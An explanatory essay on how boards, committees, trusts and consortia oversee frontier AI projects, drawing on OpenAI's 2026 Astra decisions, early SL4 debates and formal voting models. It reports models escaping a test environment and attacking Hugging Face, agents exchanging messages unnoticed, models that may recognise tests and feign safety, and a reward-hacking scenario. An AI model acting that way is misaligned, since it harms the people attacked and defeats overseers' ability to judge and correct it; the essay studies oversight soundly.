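# Oversight of advanced AI projects by boards, committees and other groups

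## What it means for a group to oversee an AI project

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI systems at or near the highest capability of the time, make a few decisions with very large consequences. They decide whether to start or continue training a system, whether to let it run inside the company with access to real computers, and whether to release it. Some of these companies, and many people who have proposed national or international AI projects, want a group to have a say in such decisions instead of leaving them to one chief executive or official. An oversight body, in this sense, is a group that reviews a project's decisions but does not run the project day to day. It may be a board, a committee, a trust, an outside evaluator or a set of governments that must agree. The practical questions are whether such a group can stop a dangerous step and how it is likely to fail.

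In the late summer of 2026, OpenAI faced two decisions of this kind about its Astra models. The company had concluded that Astra could find unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems and build attacks on them without a person guiding each step. In July, other OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted a large training run on August 28, and on September 1 it announced that it would release Astra soon, with the most advanced cyber abilities open at first only to a group of testers. The announcement describes safeguards in some detail but names no board or committee that approved either step.

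OpenAI has a committee for this, the Safety and Security Committee, which can require changes to a system, up to halting its release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Delaware's attorney general made this commitment a condition of not objecting to OpenAI's restructuring, according to the state Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). If the committee's members had the Astra file in front of them, what would they need in order to affect the outcome?

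### What the group needs

The group's mandate has to cover the decision it is overseeing. The Delaware commitment covers safety practices in development and deployment, but the only thing it mentions stopping is a release. Whether the committee could also have kept the training run paused depends on how OpenAI interprets "safety and security". Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, points out that the company has not published its interpretation. The models that attacked Hugging Face were being tested inside the company, so a power to stop only releases would come too late to prevent that kind of harm.

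The members also need to know what has happened, and most of their information comes from the people they are checking. Under OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, from September 2024, company leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee's chair has since gained the right to attend the company's board meetings and receive the same papers as its directors. These rights help with information that somebody has already gathered and recognised as important, but they are little help when nobody has. According to Not For Private Gain, an OpenAI team noticed as early as May that supposedly separate agents were exchanging messages, but did not understand the significance. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes a trade-off between insiders, who find things out more easily, and outsiders, who have less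 to lose by opposing management.

Committee members also have to understand the evidence they receive. OpenAI built a test from the Hugging Face attack, in which the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to compromise surrounding infrastructure in 56% of trials. Astra never did. A director without technical training might take that as proof of safety, whereas a specialist would want to know whether Astra had recognised the test. Schuett and colleagues warned in 2023 that future systems might only pretend to be safe under testing. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, has since appointed Paul Christiano to the committee. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021, so at least one more member would know to ask whether a model had recognised a test.

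A group that oversees an AI project may have little time for it. None of the external ethics boards that Schuett and colleagues examined seemed to require full-time work, and the AI board at Axon, which makes tasers and other police equipment, held two official meetings a year. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a rule under which automated monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the training run or evaluation. Part-time directors cannot take part in a decision made that quickly, but they can still provide oversight by setting the rule beforehand and checking afterwards whether staff followed it.

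Legal power matters when management disagrees with the group and wants to go ahead anyway. But members who use that power may lose their positions. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats. A power that members can use only once still has value, but they will probably reserve it for a more serious disagreement and may wait too long to use it.

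### The forms and their legal basis

Most forms of group oversight come from company law, and Delaware's matters most here because OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated there. Under Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, a board manages the company's business or directs those who do, unless the law or the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141* stresses that this authority belongs to the directors, not the stockholders. Directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders. Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way* explains that courts defer to the business judgement of directors who act loyally and carefully. A director of an ordinary company who wants to cancel a profitable release therefore has considerable freedom, but should be ready to explain why cancelling serves the company.

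Directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The law does not fix how much weight each gets, so two such boards could probably reach opposite decisions about the same model and both comply. OpenAI's for-profit company took this form in 2025 and accepted a stricter rule for safety and security, where its directors may consider only the company's mission and not the stockholders' financial interests.

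A trustee, by contrast, holds property or a right, such as the vote attached to certain shares, and must use it for other people's benefit or for a stated purpose. Trustees can vote a company's shares without managing the company, so a trust is a natural way to choose its directors.

The main forms of oversight body are these:

- A board of directors has general authority over a company and can replace its chief executive. The board of OpenAI's for-profit company is an example.
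- A board committee is a subgroup of directors with its own remit, to which the board can delegate almost all of its authority. The Safety and Security Committee is one, though it belongs to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and not to that of the company.
- A trust that elects directors has power over the membership of the board. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of its directors.
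- An advisory board gives opinions that management may ignore. Microsoft's AETHER Committee advises the company's leadership on AI in this way.
- An outside assessor examines a system, or the controls around it, and reports. An auditor whom a developer hires to test its safety monitoring would be one.
- In a multi-party consortium several companies or states must agree before a project takes certain steps. Three governments might each have to consent, say, before a joint laboratory trained a model above an agreed size.

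Developers can combine these forms. In September 2026, six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord with four layers of oversight. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes them: staff operate controls on the models, an internal team checks the controls, an external auditor tests whether they work, and an independent committee of the board oversees both sets of reports. The committee would learn about a model mainly through the other three layers. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House said in December that the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of that month and would aim to have the committees meet by January 31, 2027. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to develop standards, but they are not a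 consortium in the sense above, because each can still train and release models without the others' consent.

### Binding power, advice and appointments

A group's name is a poor guide to its power. A group has binding power if it can stop or reverse a decision, not just advise on it. In May 2024, OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee that included Sam Altman and could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). By September, the committee had a new membership that did not include Altman and could, together with the full board, delay a release.

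Schuett and colleagues note that an outside body with binding power under a contract still cannot physically make a company comply, and that the worst legal consequence of defiance is liability for breach of contract. A company might therefore go ahead with a release if it expected to gain more than it would pay in damages. In 2023 the only ethics board with binding power that Schuett and colleagues found was Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram and has no authority over the training of AI models.

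Advisers have some power because they can publish their objections or resign. Nine of the eleven members of Axon's board resigned in 2022, after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them first. Their resignations also effectively ended the board.

Power over a decision also differs from power over who holds office. OpenAI's committee can halt a release, while the nonprofit appoints and removes the company's directors. Anthropic's trustees likewise choose directors, who then make the decisions. The power to appoint works slowly, so it does little about a release planned for tomorrow unless those who hold it can credibly threaten to remove directors quickly. In the long run it may well be the stronger of the two, because whoever picks a committee's members can change its decisions by changing its members.

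The nonprofit's power to remove the company's directors is much less useful when the same people sit on both boards. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain observed that everyone on the nonprofit's board except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board. Directors using the power would largely have been voting on whether to remove themselves. Christiano's appointment has reduced the overlap a little, because he has a vote on the nonprofit's board but is only an observer on the company's.

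### Wrongful approval and wrongful block

An oversight body can err by approving an unsafe step or by blocking a safe one. If it becomes more cautious without learning anything new, it will approve fewer unsafe steps but block more safe ones. To reduce both errors, it needs better information or better judgement.

How cautious it should be depends on the size of the two losses. Let *p* be the probability that the step is unsafe, *H* the harm if an unsafe step proceeds, and *D* the cost of stopping a safe one. Approving has an expected loss of *pH*, and blocking has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*D*, so the group does better to block whenever

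*p* > *D* / (*D* + *H*).

If the harm and the loss from a needless stop would be equally large, the group should block only when it thinks harm is more likely than not. If the harm would be 99 times as large as that loss, the group should block whenever it thinks the probability of harm is above 1%.

Irreversible harm usually makes *H* large, and it also removes the chance to correct the error. By contrast, a group that wrongly blocks a release can reconsider it the next month, and the error may cause only a month's delay. Resubmission makes wrongful approval more likely, because managers can bring back a blocked proposal and each review is another chance to approve an unsafe step. A committee that is right nine times out of ten therefore offers less protection than it seems to. If it had a 10% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe step at each review, and the reviews were independent, the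 step would have a 41% chance of getting through in five submissions. That number is only an illustration, because real reviews are not independent and a resubmitted proposal may contain real fixes.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule fits this reasoning well because staff who pause a training run over a false alarm can restart it. Other blocks are harder to undo, since a rival with weaker safeguards may release first, or defenders may go without a tool that would have found a security flaw before an attacker did. *D* is then large too, which weakens the argument for blocking when in doubt.

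It also matters what happens if the group does nothing. Schuett and colleagues warn that a board which requires too large a majority, or too many members present, may tend towards inaction. A deadlock blocks a release that needs the group's consent, but allows one that goes ahead unless the group intervenes. It is not entirely clear from public descriptions which arrangement applies to OpenAI's committee, since the Delaware Department of Justice describes a power to halt releases and Not For Private Gain describes a right to approve them.

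### Two reasons for using a group

People may want a group to oversee an AI project because they expect better judgement from several people, who can catch mistakes that one would miss. Or they may want to prevent any one person from controlling a very powerful technology, however good that person's judgement is. These are different aims, though people often hold both.

A decision from September 2026 shows the difference between judgement and control. OpenAI withheld a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, from the public. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited the company for the decision but objected that a private company had made it, seemingly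 on its own. Someone who cares only about judgement has little to object to, but someone who cares about control will notice that the next decision could go the other way and nobody outside the company would be able to stop it.

An oversight body can improve a project's decisions without preventing any one party from controlling it, or the reverse. A panel of excellent scientists may greatly improve a chief executive's decisions, but he keeps sole control if he picks the members and can dismiss them. A consortium of mutually suspicious governments, each with a veto, may prevent any one government from controlling the project and still judge the technical evidence badly. The two purposes also call for different members. It helps the group's judgement if members know the subject and tend to make different mistakes. To prevent sole control, members must not all answer to the same person, but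 they can use a veto effectively even if they know little about the subject. Capture, in which an oversight body comes to serve the people it is meant to check, tends to defeat both purposes.

### What the evidence can establish

Different kinds of evidence about whether such groups work support different kinds of claims. Early arguments for and against committees can show which failures people foresaw and whether their reasoning is coherent, but not how often those failures happen. Formal models give exact results, such as how a voting rule changes the rate of each kind of error, but these results hold only if the models' assumptions do. Observation is needed to establish, for example, whether real directors err independently of one another. Laboratory experiments can isolate a cause, but their participants usually have little at stake and have only just met.

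Other hazardous fields offer decades of decisions made with lives at stake, but it is hard to judge how closely those fields resemble AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are the closest cases. Studying them can prove that a given failure is possible, but they are only two companies, and outsiders see little of what their boards discuss. Comparisons across the industry can establish which rules companies have published and which posts they have filled, but much less about what happens when a committee says no. Simulations of shared control can reveal moves that the designers of an agreement overlooked, but a player who gives up a veto in an exercise loses no real power, whereas a government would.

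## Early arguments over committees in the singularity community

In the early 2000s, no AI project was close to matching people's general abilities, but a few researchers and enthusiasts were already arguing about who should control one that was. Many of them posted on SL4, a mailing list about the singularity, the point at which machines smarter than people would drive change too fast for people to follow. They argued mostly about government inspectors, who raise much the same problem as boards and committees because they too review a project that they do not run and may not understand.

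Eliezer Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a nonprofit that hoped to work out how to build a "Friendly" AI, one that would reliably act for humanity's good. Bill Hibbard, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was SIAI's most persistent critic on politics. Ben Goertzel was developing his own AI system, Novamente, and often took a position between theirs.

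### Hibbard's charge that the Institute ignored politics

In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky expected any regulations Congress adopted to be "completely unworkable". He put more trust in the likelihood that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who would be best able to make an AI safe. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Hibbard called this a fundamental error.

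Hibbard argued that only wealthy organisations could afford the largest computers. Well-meaning individuals might make breakthroughs, but these organisations would hire them, buy their results or read their papers. The organisations would then decide what their AIs were for, which meant profit for a company and political or military power for a government. Hibbard wanted an agency to monitor AI development and enforce rules, and a strong public movement to push the government to act.

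He also complained that the Institute's guidelines left words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" undefined, so that an organisation building an AI could define them to suit itself. OpenAI today has similar freedom to define "safety and security".

*Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Yudkowsky, 2003) replied within a day that Hibbard had misidentified the danger. Yudkowsky argued that few people want to destroy the world, and that someone was more likely to do it by accident, by using enormous computing power to create an AI without understanding it. He thought anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could also give it values that fairly represented humanity, so there would be nothing to fight over. He found it hard to believe that a person with that skill would use it for anything "so small and mean" as private gain.

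The reply lists six assumptions that Yudkowsky attributed to Hibbard and rejected. One was that government workers could tell from an AI's design whether it was safe. Another was that society would gain more by settling conflicts of interest over AI than it would lose by overruling more competent people. Yudkowsky added that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless the researcher already understood enough to have written them. By this argument, even a well-informed inspector with a good checklist could not make a project safe if the team did not understand its own work.

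Hibbard replied on the same thread that people already expect government workers to regulate the design and operation of nuclear plants. Later that month, he said regulators would not have to figure out a design on their own, because its designers would have to convince them it was safe. He also thought it was simply prejudice to call government employees too stupid for the job, since some had worked on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

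Shifting the burden of proof helps, but less than the nuclear comparison suggests. Nuclear inspectors can check a design against established physics, but nobody in 2003 had a comparable theory of AI, and Yudkowsky admitted in his reply that his own was incomplete. Without such a theory, a regulator may not be able to tell a sound safety case from a merely persuasive one.

### One regulation in enough detail to enforce

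Yudkowsky then challenged supporters of regulation to name one rule, specific enough to enforce, that would improve the odds of a safe singularity. He said none of them had managed it so far. Hibbard tried on May 29, 2003, after warning that he had no practical experience of regulation.

Hibbard's draft would require any machine that learned and could perform at least *N* mathematical operations per second to start with human happiness as its only reinforcement value, meaning the only thing its learning rewarded. He guessed that *N* might be about 10¹⁵. Experts on human behaviour would train a separate program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language.

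Hibbard described two ways to enforce the rule. The stricter one reserved powerful learning machines for a government project, with exemptions for mundane uses. The looser one also licensed outside projects, placed inspectors inside their design teams, and required the designers to convince those inspectors that they complied. In both versions, the national academies of science and engineering would oversee reviews of every design. To catch illegal projects, he suggested informers, controls on powerful chips, and an international body like the one that inspects nuclear facilities.

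The embedded inspectors would see the work as it happened rather than depend on managers' briefings. But they would be enforcing a particular rule, which Yudkowsky attacked the same day. Hibbard quotes him as objecting that an AI could satisfy the rule with a drug that made people euphoric, or with vast numbers of microscopic mannequins. The AI would appear to work until it could physically replace people.

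Hibbard replied in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) that this objection imagined a superintelligent mind worse than ordinary people at telling humans from dolls. His reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because an AI could know that a mannequin is not a person and still pursue mannequins if the program that supplied its reward could not tell the difference. Inspectors who did their job faultlessly would then have certified a dangerous machine, and more diligence or independence would not have prevented the mistake.

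The threshold is also out of date. A single high-end AI chip can now perform about 10¹⁵ simple operations per second, so Hibbard's rule would cover many harmless machines. Raising the threshold would not solve a problem with regulation in general that Goertzel and Pitt (2012) raised in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*. They doubted that anyone could write a rigorous test to distinguish narrow AI, such as a call-centre chatbot or a cleaning robot, from a system well on the way to general intelligence. A workshop of about a dozen specialists had tried to devise such tests and reached no definite conclusion. Where a written rule fails, a standing group could at least decide case by case, though it would still need some idea of what to look for.

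### How much time an overseer would have

Goertzel thought that much of the quarrel was about how fast AI would advance. In a message of May 23, 2003, which Hibbard quotes, he distinguished between people who expected a "hard takeoff", in which one AI system improves itself very rapidly after a radical insight, and people who expected a "soft takeoff", a gradual approach to true AI. He wrote that regulation and careful peer review were potentially relevant to a soft takeoff, while much of what the Institute said was more relevant to a hard one. He guessed that the takeoff would be "semi-hard", which he did not find very reassuring.

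Hibbard expected years or decades between the first intelligent machines and the singularity. He thought regulating the research of 2003 would do more harm than good, because nothing in it approached real intelligence. Yudkowsky worried about AIs that could improve themselves rapidly and said he might dismiss the rest as "ordinary politics". So they could have agreed that an agency would be useful for slowly improving systems and still disagreed about whether to rely on one.

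AI progress since then has been slow enough for companies to set up committees, and for OpenAI to pause some training in 2026 and restart it weeks later. This is evidence against the idea that overseers would never get a chance to act, but it is much weaker evidence about later stages, when AI systems may do most of the research themselves.

In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) compared an AI that would repeatedly improve itself while promoting happiness, growth and choice with an AI dictator that would keep the peace and stop people from creating dangerous technologies. He tentatively preferred the first, but wanted much more research on primitive AIs before anyone chose. He did not conclude that a committee should take charge. In *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, Goertzel (2012) returned to the idea of a machine overseer, this time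 with mildly superhuman intelligence and powers of surveillance, which might delay the singularity until people understood it better. But somebody would first have to approve such an AI, and a group that could not judge an ordinary advanced AI would probably struggle to judge this one.

### Collective volition and the choice of who decides

In his essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky tried to keep any small group from choosing an advanced AI's values. He used "volition" for what a person would want if they were not mistaken about the facts. Someone who wants a diamond that is in box B, but wrongly guesses that it is in box A, will choose box A, but in this sense wants box B. He proposed building a system that would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, and then act where those wishes agreed. Hibbard and others called this proposal Collective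 Volition. The programmers would design the procedure but not choose the outcome. Yudkowsky also discussed a final check, in which someone would review the predicted outcome before it took effect and could veto but not revise it.

Such a veto would do little for anyone worried about the programmers' power, since the programmers would still have built the procedure. It is better suited to catching an obvious disaster. Whoever held it would also need to understand a much more intelligent system's description of a future.

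Hibbard thought that the 2004 proposal improved on the earlier guidelines but still discounted politics. He found one section confused, and read it as advice to ignore political fights over AI design because well-meaning and malicious designers were equally likely to fail. He thought this left a good outcome possible only if the Institute finished first, which he considered very unlikely against Google, IBM, Microsoft and the US Department of Defense. If the Institute did get ahead, he expected the government to take over its work. He cited George Davida, a computer scientist who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. The government responded by threatening him with prison if he continued or publicised the work.

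The Davida case only partly supports Hibbard. It shows that a government may intervene in private research that it considers a threat to national security. But Hibbard also noted that the government later more or less gave up trying to suppress encryption research, so its power to seize one project did not give it lasting control of the field.

Hibbard's better argument was that a failure of Collective Volition would not stop other projects. The proposal allowed for the system finding no reliable answer and therefore not creating superintelligent minds, but a less careful project could still create them.

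Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI and global risk sorts such plans by how much cooperation they need. Some need everyone to cooperate, so a single defector can ruin them. Others need a majority, for instance of legislators or voters. The least demanding need only local cooperation, which means enough talent, money and determination in one place to complete a particular task. A worldwide promise never to build dangerous AI would need unanimity, Hibbard's agency would need a majority, and a small team trying to build a safe AI before anyone else would need only local cooperation. Later proposals for consortia differ in how much cooperation they need, depending on whether every member holds a veto.

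A local plan is easier to start, but other groups can start one too. If many teams can each act alone, the most overconfident is likely to act first, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. The Institute took the local option seriously for years. Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), which dates from after the Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes the question of whether MIRI should think mainly about building its own Friendly AI.

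Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, written in 2017 and published in 2022, describes what a project would need to handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. One requirement is trustworthy command, a chain of command that people can trust with legal and practical control of the project's work. Another is that somebody on the project understands alignment deeply enough to invent new safety measures and has the technical control or political standing to get them adopted.

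In 2003 Yudkowsky had expected good intentions to come more or less automatically with deep understanding. By listing the two separately, he allowed that a project could have one without the other. He also asked for both practical and legal control. That distinction mattered in 2023, when OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman but could not make the dismissal last.

### The argument from technical understanding

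Yudkowsky's case against relying on outside overseers comes to roughly this:

1. Only people with a deep understanding of an advanced AI can judge whether a step is safe.
2. The members of an oversight group will usually lack that understanding.
3. Meeting as a group, or following rules that an expert wrote, will not supply it.
4. Therefore, such a group cannot reliably tell safe steps from unsafe ones.

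The claimed lack of expertise among committee members is the easiest problem to fix. A company can appoint specialists, as the OpenAI Foundation did with Paul Christiano, and pay them to study the system full time. It is less clear whether a reviewer needs to understand a system as well as its designer does. Checking a proof is often easier than finding one, but finding a hidden flaw in an AI may be as hard as building it, particularly if the AI can recognise when it is being tested.

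The conclusion also supports the developers less than Yudkowsky's early writing suggested. If nobody yet understands how to make an advanced AI safe, the developers can't judge the step reliably either. An ignorant group with a veto might then be useful because it could refuse permission until somebody had a convincing case. It would wrongly block some safe steps, and management might eventually replace it, but these drawbacks of caution aren't reasons to trust the developers.

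Researchers could test much of this. They could plant known flaws in AI systems, give the same safety case to specialists and to ordinary directors, and count how many flaws each group caught. They could also compare groups that had to find the problem themselves with groups that could make the developers prove their case. If the groups did well, the argument would be weaker for systems like the ones tested, though a much more capable AI might hide its flaws better.

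### The argument from unchecked power

Hibbard's case against trusting a small team can be put this way:

1. Whoever controls the first very advanced AI may gain great power over everyone else.
2. Nobody can be sure beforehand that the team, or the organisation that owns its work, will use that power for the general good.
3. If nobody outside can stop the project, others may be unable to correct a bad choice in time.
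4. Therefore, a small team should not have such power without outside supervision.

Yudkowsky disputed the second premise, arguing in 2003 that anyone capable of creating a Friendly AI would understand cooperation well enough not to use the AI selfishly. He offered no evidence that technical and moral ability are so closely linked. Even if they are, Hibbard's argument still applies to a team of decent people if their employer can overrule or replace them. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a later survey of strategic questions, still includes the question of how to be sure that a Friendly AI development team will be altruistic.

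Good intentions are not enough when sincere people disagree. In his 2004 essay, Goertzel objected to giving an AI the shared moral views of humanity, partly because most people believe in God and he considered that belief ethically undesirable. He felt responsible for keeping it out of any AI he helped create, though he acknowledged that this might look "bizarrely egomaniacal". Yudkowsky wrote in January 2005 that if Novamente ever succeeded, everyone would die. Both men meant well and had thought about the subject for years, but neither could have safely left the decision to the other.

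Hibbard's argument also has a gap, because it does not say who should supervise. He warned that governments would build AIs to serve political and military power, yet he proposed to put a government in charge of the leading project. He relied on elections and public pressure to keep that government in check. Those might work over years, but they would help little if the decisive steps took days or happened in secret. Hibbard thought secrecy would not last long in an open society with many whistleblowers.

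The record of real developers provides evidence on some of these arguments, especially on whether founders keep their promises when doing so goes against their interests, and whether owners overrule their safety staff. What people would do with far more power than any company has yet held is harder to test. Even if a team behaved well for years while competitors, courts and a free press could restrain it, that would not show how it would behave once none of them could stop it.

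## Formal models of group decisions

Yudkowsky doubted that outsiders could judge an AI project, but Hibbard thought they could if the designers had to convince them. Neither estimated how often such a group would be wrong. Mathematicians and economists have simple models for calculating this error rate, given a few assumptions about the group's members.

Suppose a five-member board must judge whether a step proposed by a developer, such as a large training run, is safe or unsafe. Each member has a 0.7 probability of judging correctly, a figure chosen only for illustration. The members err independently, so one member's mistake doesn't change the chance that another makes one.

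### The jury theorem

If the majority decides, the group is right when at least three members are. There are ten ways to pick which three are right, five ways to pick which four, and one way for all five to be right, so the probability is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.837.

If five members vote independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. With eleven such members the figure is 92%, and with twenty-one it is 97%. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result, now called the jury theorem, in 1785. If all members are independently right with the same probability, and that probability is above one half, a larger group's majority vote is more reliable, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. If the probability is below one half, the effect reverses. The majority of five members who are each right 40% of the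 time is right only 32% of the time, and adding members lowers that figure further.

This partly answers Yudkowsky's argument from technical understanding, because a large enough group of people who are slightly better than chance can outperform a good expert. But they have to be better than chance. People who know nothing about AI would be right about half the time, but people who trust a test that the AI has learned to recognise could be wrong about nearly every unsafe system. Adding more of these people would make the group more likely to misjudge such a system.

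The theorem also assumes that the question has a right answer, which Dietrich and Spiekermann call its main metaphysical assumption in *Jury Theorems*. There is a right answer to whether a training run will cause a disaster, even if nobody knows it yet. But whether a 1% risk of disaster is worth taking for a new medicine depends partly on values, and voting on that question settles the disagreement without making anyone more likely to be correct.

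The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on jury theorems also describes rival theorems in which a small group is best, or in which even enormous groups remain fallible. These theorems use different assumptions, several of which make the model more like a real oversight body.

### Voting rules and the two errors

A majority vote treats wrongful approval and wrongful block alike. The group can trade one for the other by changing how many of the five must approve before a step goes ahead:

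| Approvals needed | Chance that an unsafe step proceeds | Chance that a safe step is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.832 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.472 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 0.472 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.832 |

If all five members must approve, an unsafe step proceeds only when all five are wrong, which has probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.002. But a safe step proceeds only when all five are right, which has probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. If any one member can let the step proceed, an unsafe step is stopped only when all five correctly object, so it proceeds with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83.

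*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) studies these trade-offs for organisations that accept or reject projects. In its committees, every member reviews every project, and a set number must approve it. In a hierarchy, each reviewer passes up only the projects they approve, and the top reviewer must approve them too. In a polyarchy, a project goes from one reviewer to another until one accepts it or all have rejected it.

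A five-level hierarchy makes the same errors as a committee that needs all five approvals, but it needs fewer reviews because it stops at the first rejection. If each member is right 70% of the time, an unsafe step gets about 1.4 reviews on average and a safe step about 2.8, while the committee always carries out five. However, the hierarchy is slower for steps that pass, because its reviewers work one after another. Sah and Stiglitz note that delay can reduce a project's value when competitors are pursuing the same thing, as in a patent race.

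A developer whose safety team, chief executive and board committee must each approve a release has a three-level hierarchy. If each were independently right 70% of the time, an unsafe release would have a 2.7% chance of being approved. That figure is probably too low, because Sah and Stiglitz assume that reviewers make the same errors whatever structure they work in. A board committee that knows the safety team has already approved a model may well review it less closely, and the safety team may be less careful because the committee will review the model later.

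In their earlier working paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) compared hierarchies with polyarchies and judged the conditions that favour polyarchies more plausible. That is reassuring for an economy in which inventors can take a rejected idea to another investor and a bad idea mostly costs its backers money. It is much less so for AI systems, because a developer's mistake could harm people who never agreed to the risk.

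### How many approvals to require

The right number depends, as before, on the harm *H* from a wrongful approval, the cost *D* of a wrongful block and the probability *p* that the step is unsafe, here as it stands before anyone votes. A member is 7/3 times as likely to approve a safe step as an unsafe one (0.7 against 0.3). So each approval multiplies the odds that the step is safe by 7/3, and each objection divides them by 7/3. If *k* of the five approve, the odds that it is safe become

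((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (7/3)^(2*k* − 5).

The group should let the step proceed when these odds are greater than *H*/*D*, which means when

(7/3)^(2*k* − 5) > *pH* / ((1 − *p*)*D*).

Sah and Stiglitz use the quantity on the right, *R*, to summarise how bad the mix of projects is. If *R* is 1, a majority is the best rule. If it is between 2.3 and 12.7, four of the five members should have to approve, and if it is between 12.7 and 69, all five should. Above 69, even five approvals are not enough.

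Suppose half of all proposed steps are unsafe and an unsafe step does 99 times as much harm as a needless stop, so *R* is 99. Even after five approvals, a step has a 1.4% chance of being unsafe. At these stakes the group should tolerate at most a 1% chance, so it should refuse every step without voting. If only one step in ten is unsafe, *R* falls to 11 and four approvals are enough.

Better members change this a lot. If each were right 90% of the time, each approval would multiply the odds of safety by nine, and with *R* at 99 the group could safely act on four approvals out of five. It would let through 92% of safe steps and about one unsafe step in 2,200. This illustrates Sah and Stiglitz's proof that, when members are equally prone to both errors, the best rule moves closer to a simple majority as the members improve. At least in this model, a stricter voting rule is a poor substitute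 for members who understand what they are reviewing, which supports appointing specialists.

Sah and Stiglitz also show that a larger committee should require more approvals, but that the number of approvals should grow by less than the number of members. A board that grows from five members to nine and still requires only three approvals becomes much laxer, perhaps without anyone intending it.

The formula needs a value for *p*, and an oversight body is unlikely to have a good one. Sah and Stiglitz assume that the organisation knows the quality of its projects and that this quality stays fixed. However, a developer chooses what to bring to its committee. Its managers may propose riskier steps if they expect an easy review, or drop their worst ideas beforehand if they expect a hard one. A committee could therefore do a lot of good while rarely blocking anything, even if someone who saw only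 its votes might think it useless.

### Members who rely on the same briefing

The figures so far depend heavily on the assumption that members judge independently. Suppose instead that half the time all five members adopt the conclusion of the same management briefing, which is right with probability 0.7, and that they otherwise judge independently. Each member is still right 70% of the time, so testing them individually would reveal nothing unusual.

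If all five must approve, the probability that an unsafe step proceeds becomes

0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.151.

That is about 62 times the figure for independent members. A majority vote is also right less often, 77% of the time instead of 84%. Adding members cannot raise this above 85%, because half the time they all repeat whatever is in the briefing.

Having one member who never relies on the briefing works much better. If one of the five always judges independently while the other four behave as before, an unsafe step proceeds with probability 0.5 × 0.3² + 0.5 × 0.3⁵, or about 0.046. That member doesn't have to be cleverer than the others, because the improvement comes from a separate source of information, such as a trusted contact on the technical staff or the right to run tests.

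Shared briefings also change how much evidence a vote provides. Five approvals from independent members would multiply the odds that a step is safe by 69. If the members may all have followed the briefing, five approvals multiply the odds by only 2.9, slightly more than one member's approval would. A four-to-one vote multiplies them by 12.7, because members who had all adopted the briefing's conclusion would not have split. In this example, the group should therefore be more confident that a step is safe when one member objects than when all five approve.

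*When Consensus Acquits* makes a similar argument about capture. An honest panel of judges looks most like a captured one when all the judges agree, so a court that might be captured does best to treat a unanimous conviction with suspicion. The paper finds such a rule in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court. An AI oversight body probably shouldn't copy the rule, because a developer that wanted approval could arrange for one friendly member to object. Asking each member before any discussion what they concluded, and from what evidence, would be more useful.

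Making members fully independent would be a mistake, even if it were possible. In an earlier *Jury Theorems* working paper, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue that independence and competence conflict. Members become more competent by studying the best evidence, but if they all study the same evidence, they also become more likely to make the same mistake. For a frontier model, much of the best evidence may come from the developer's own tests. If the model behaved well only because it recognised those tests, the results will mislead all the members, however carefully they study them.

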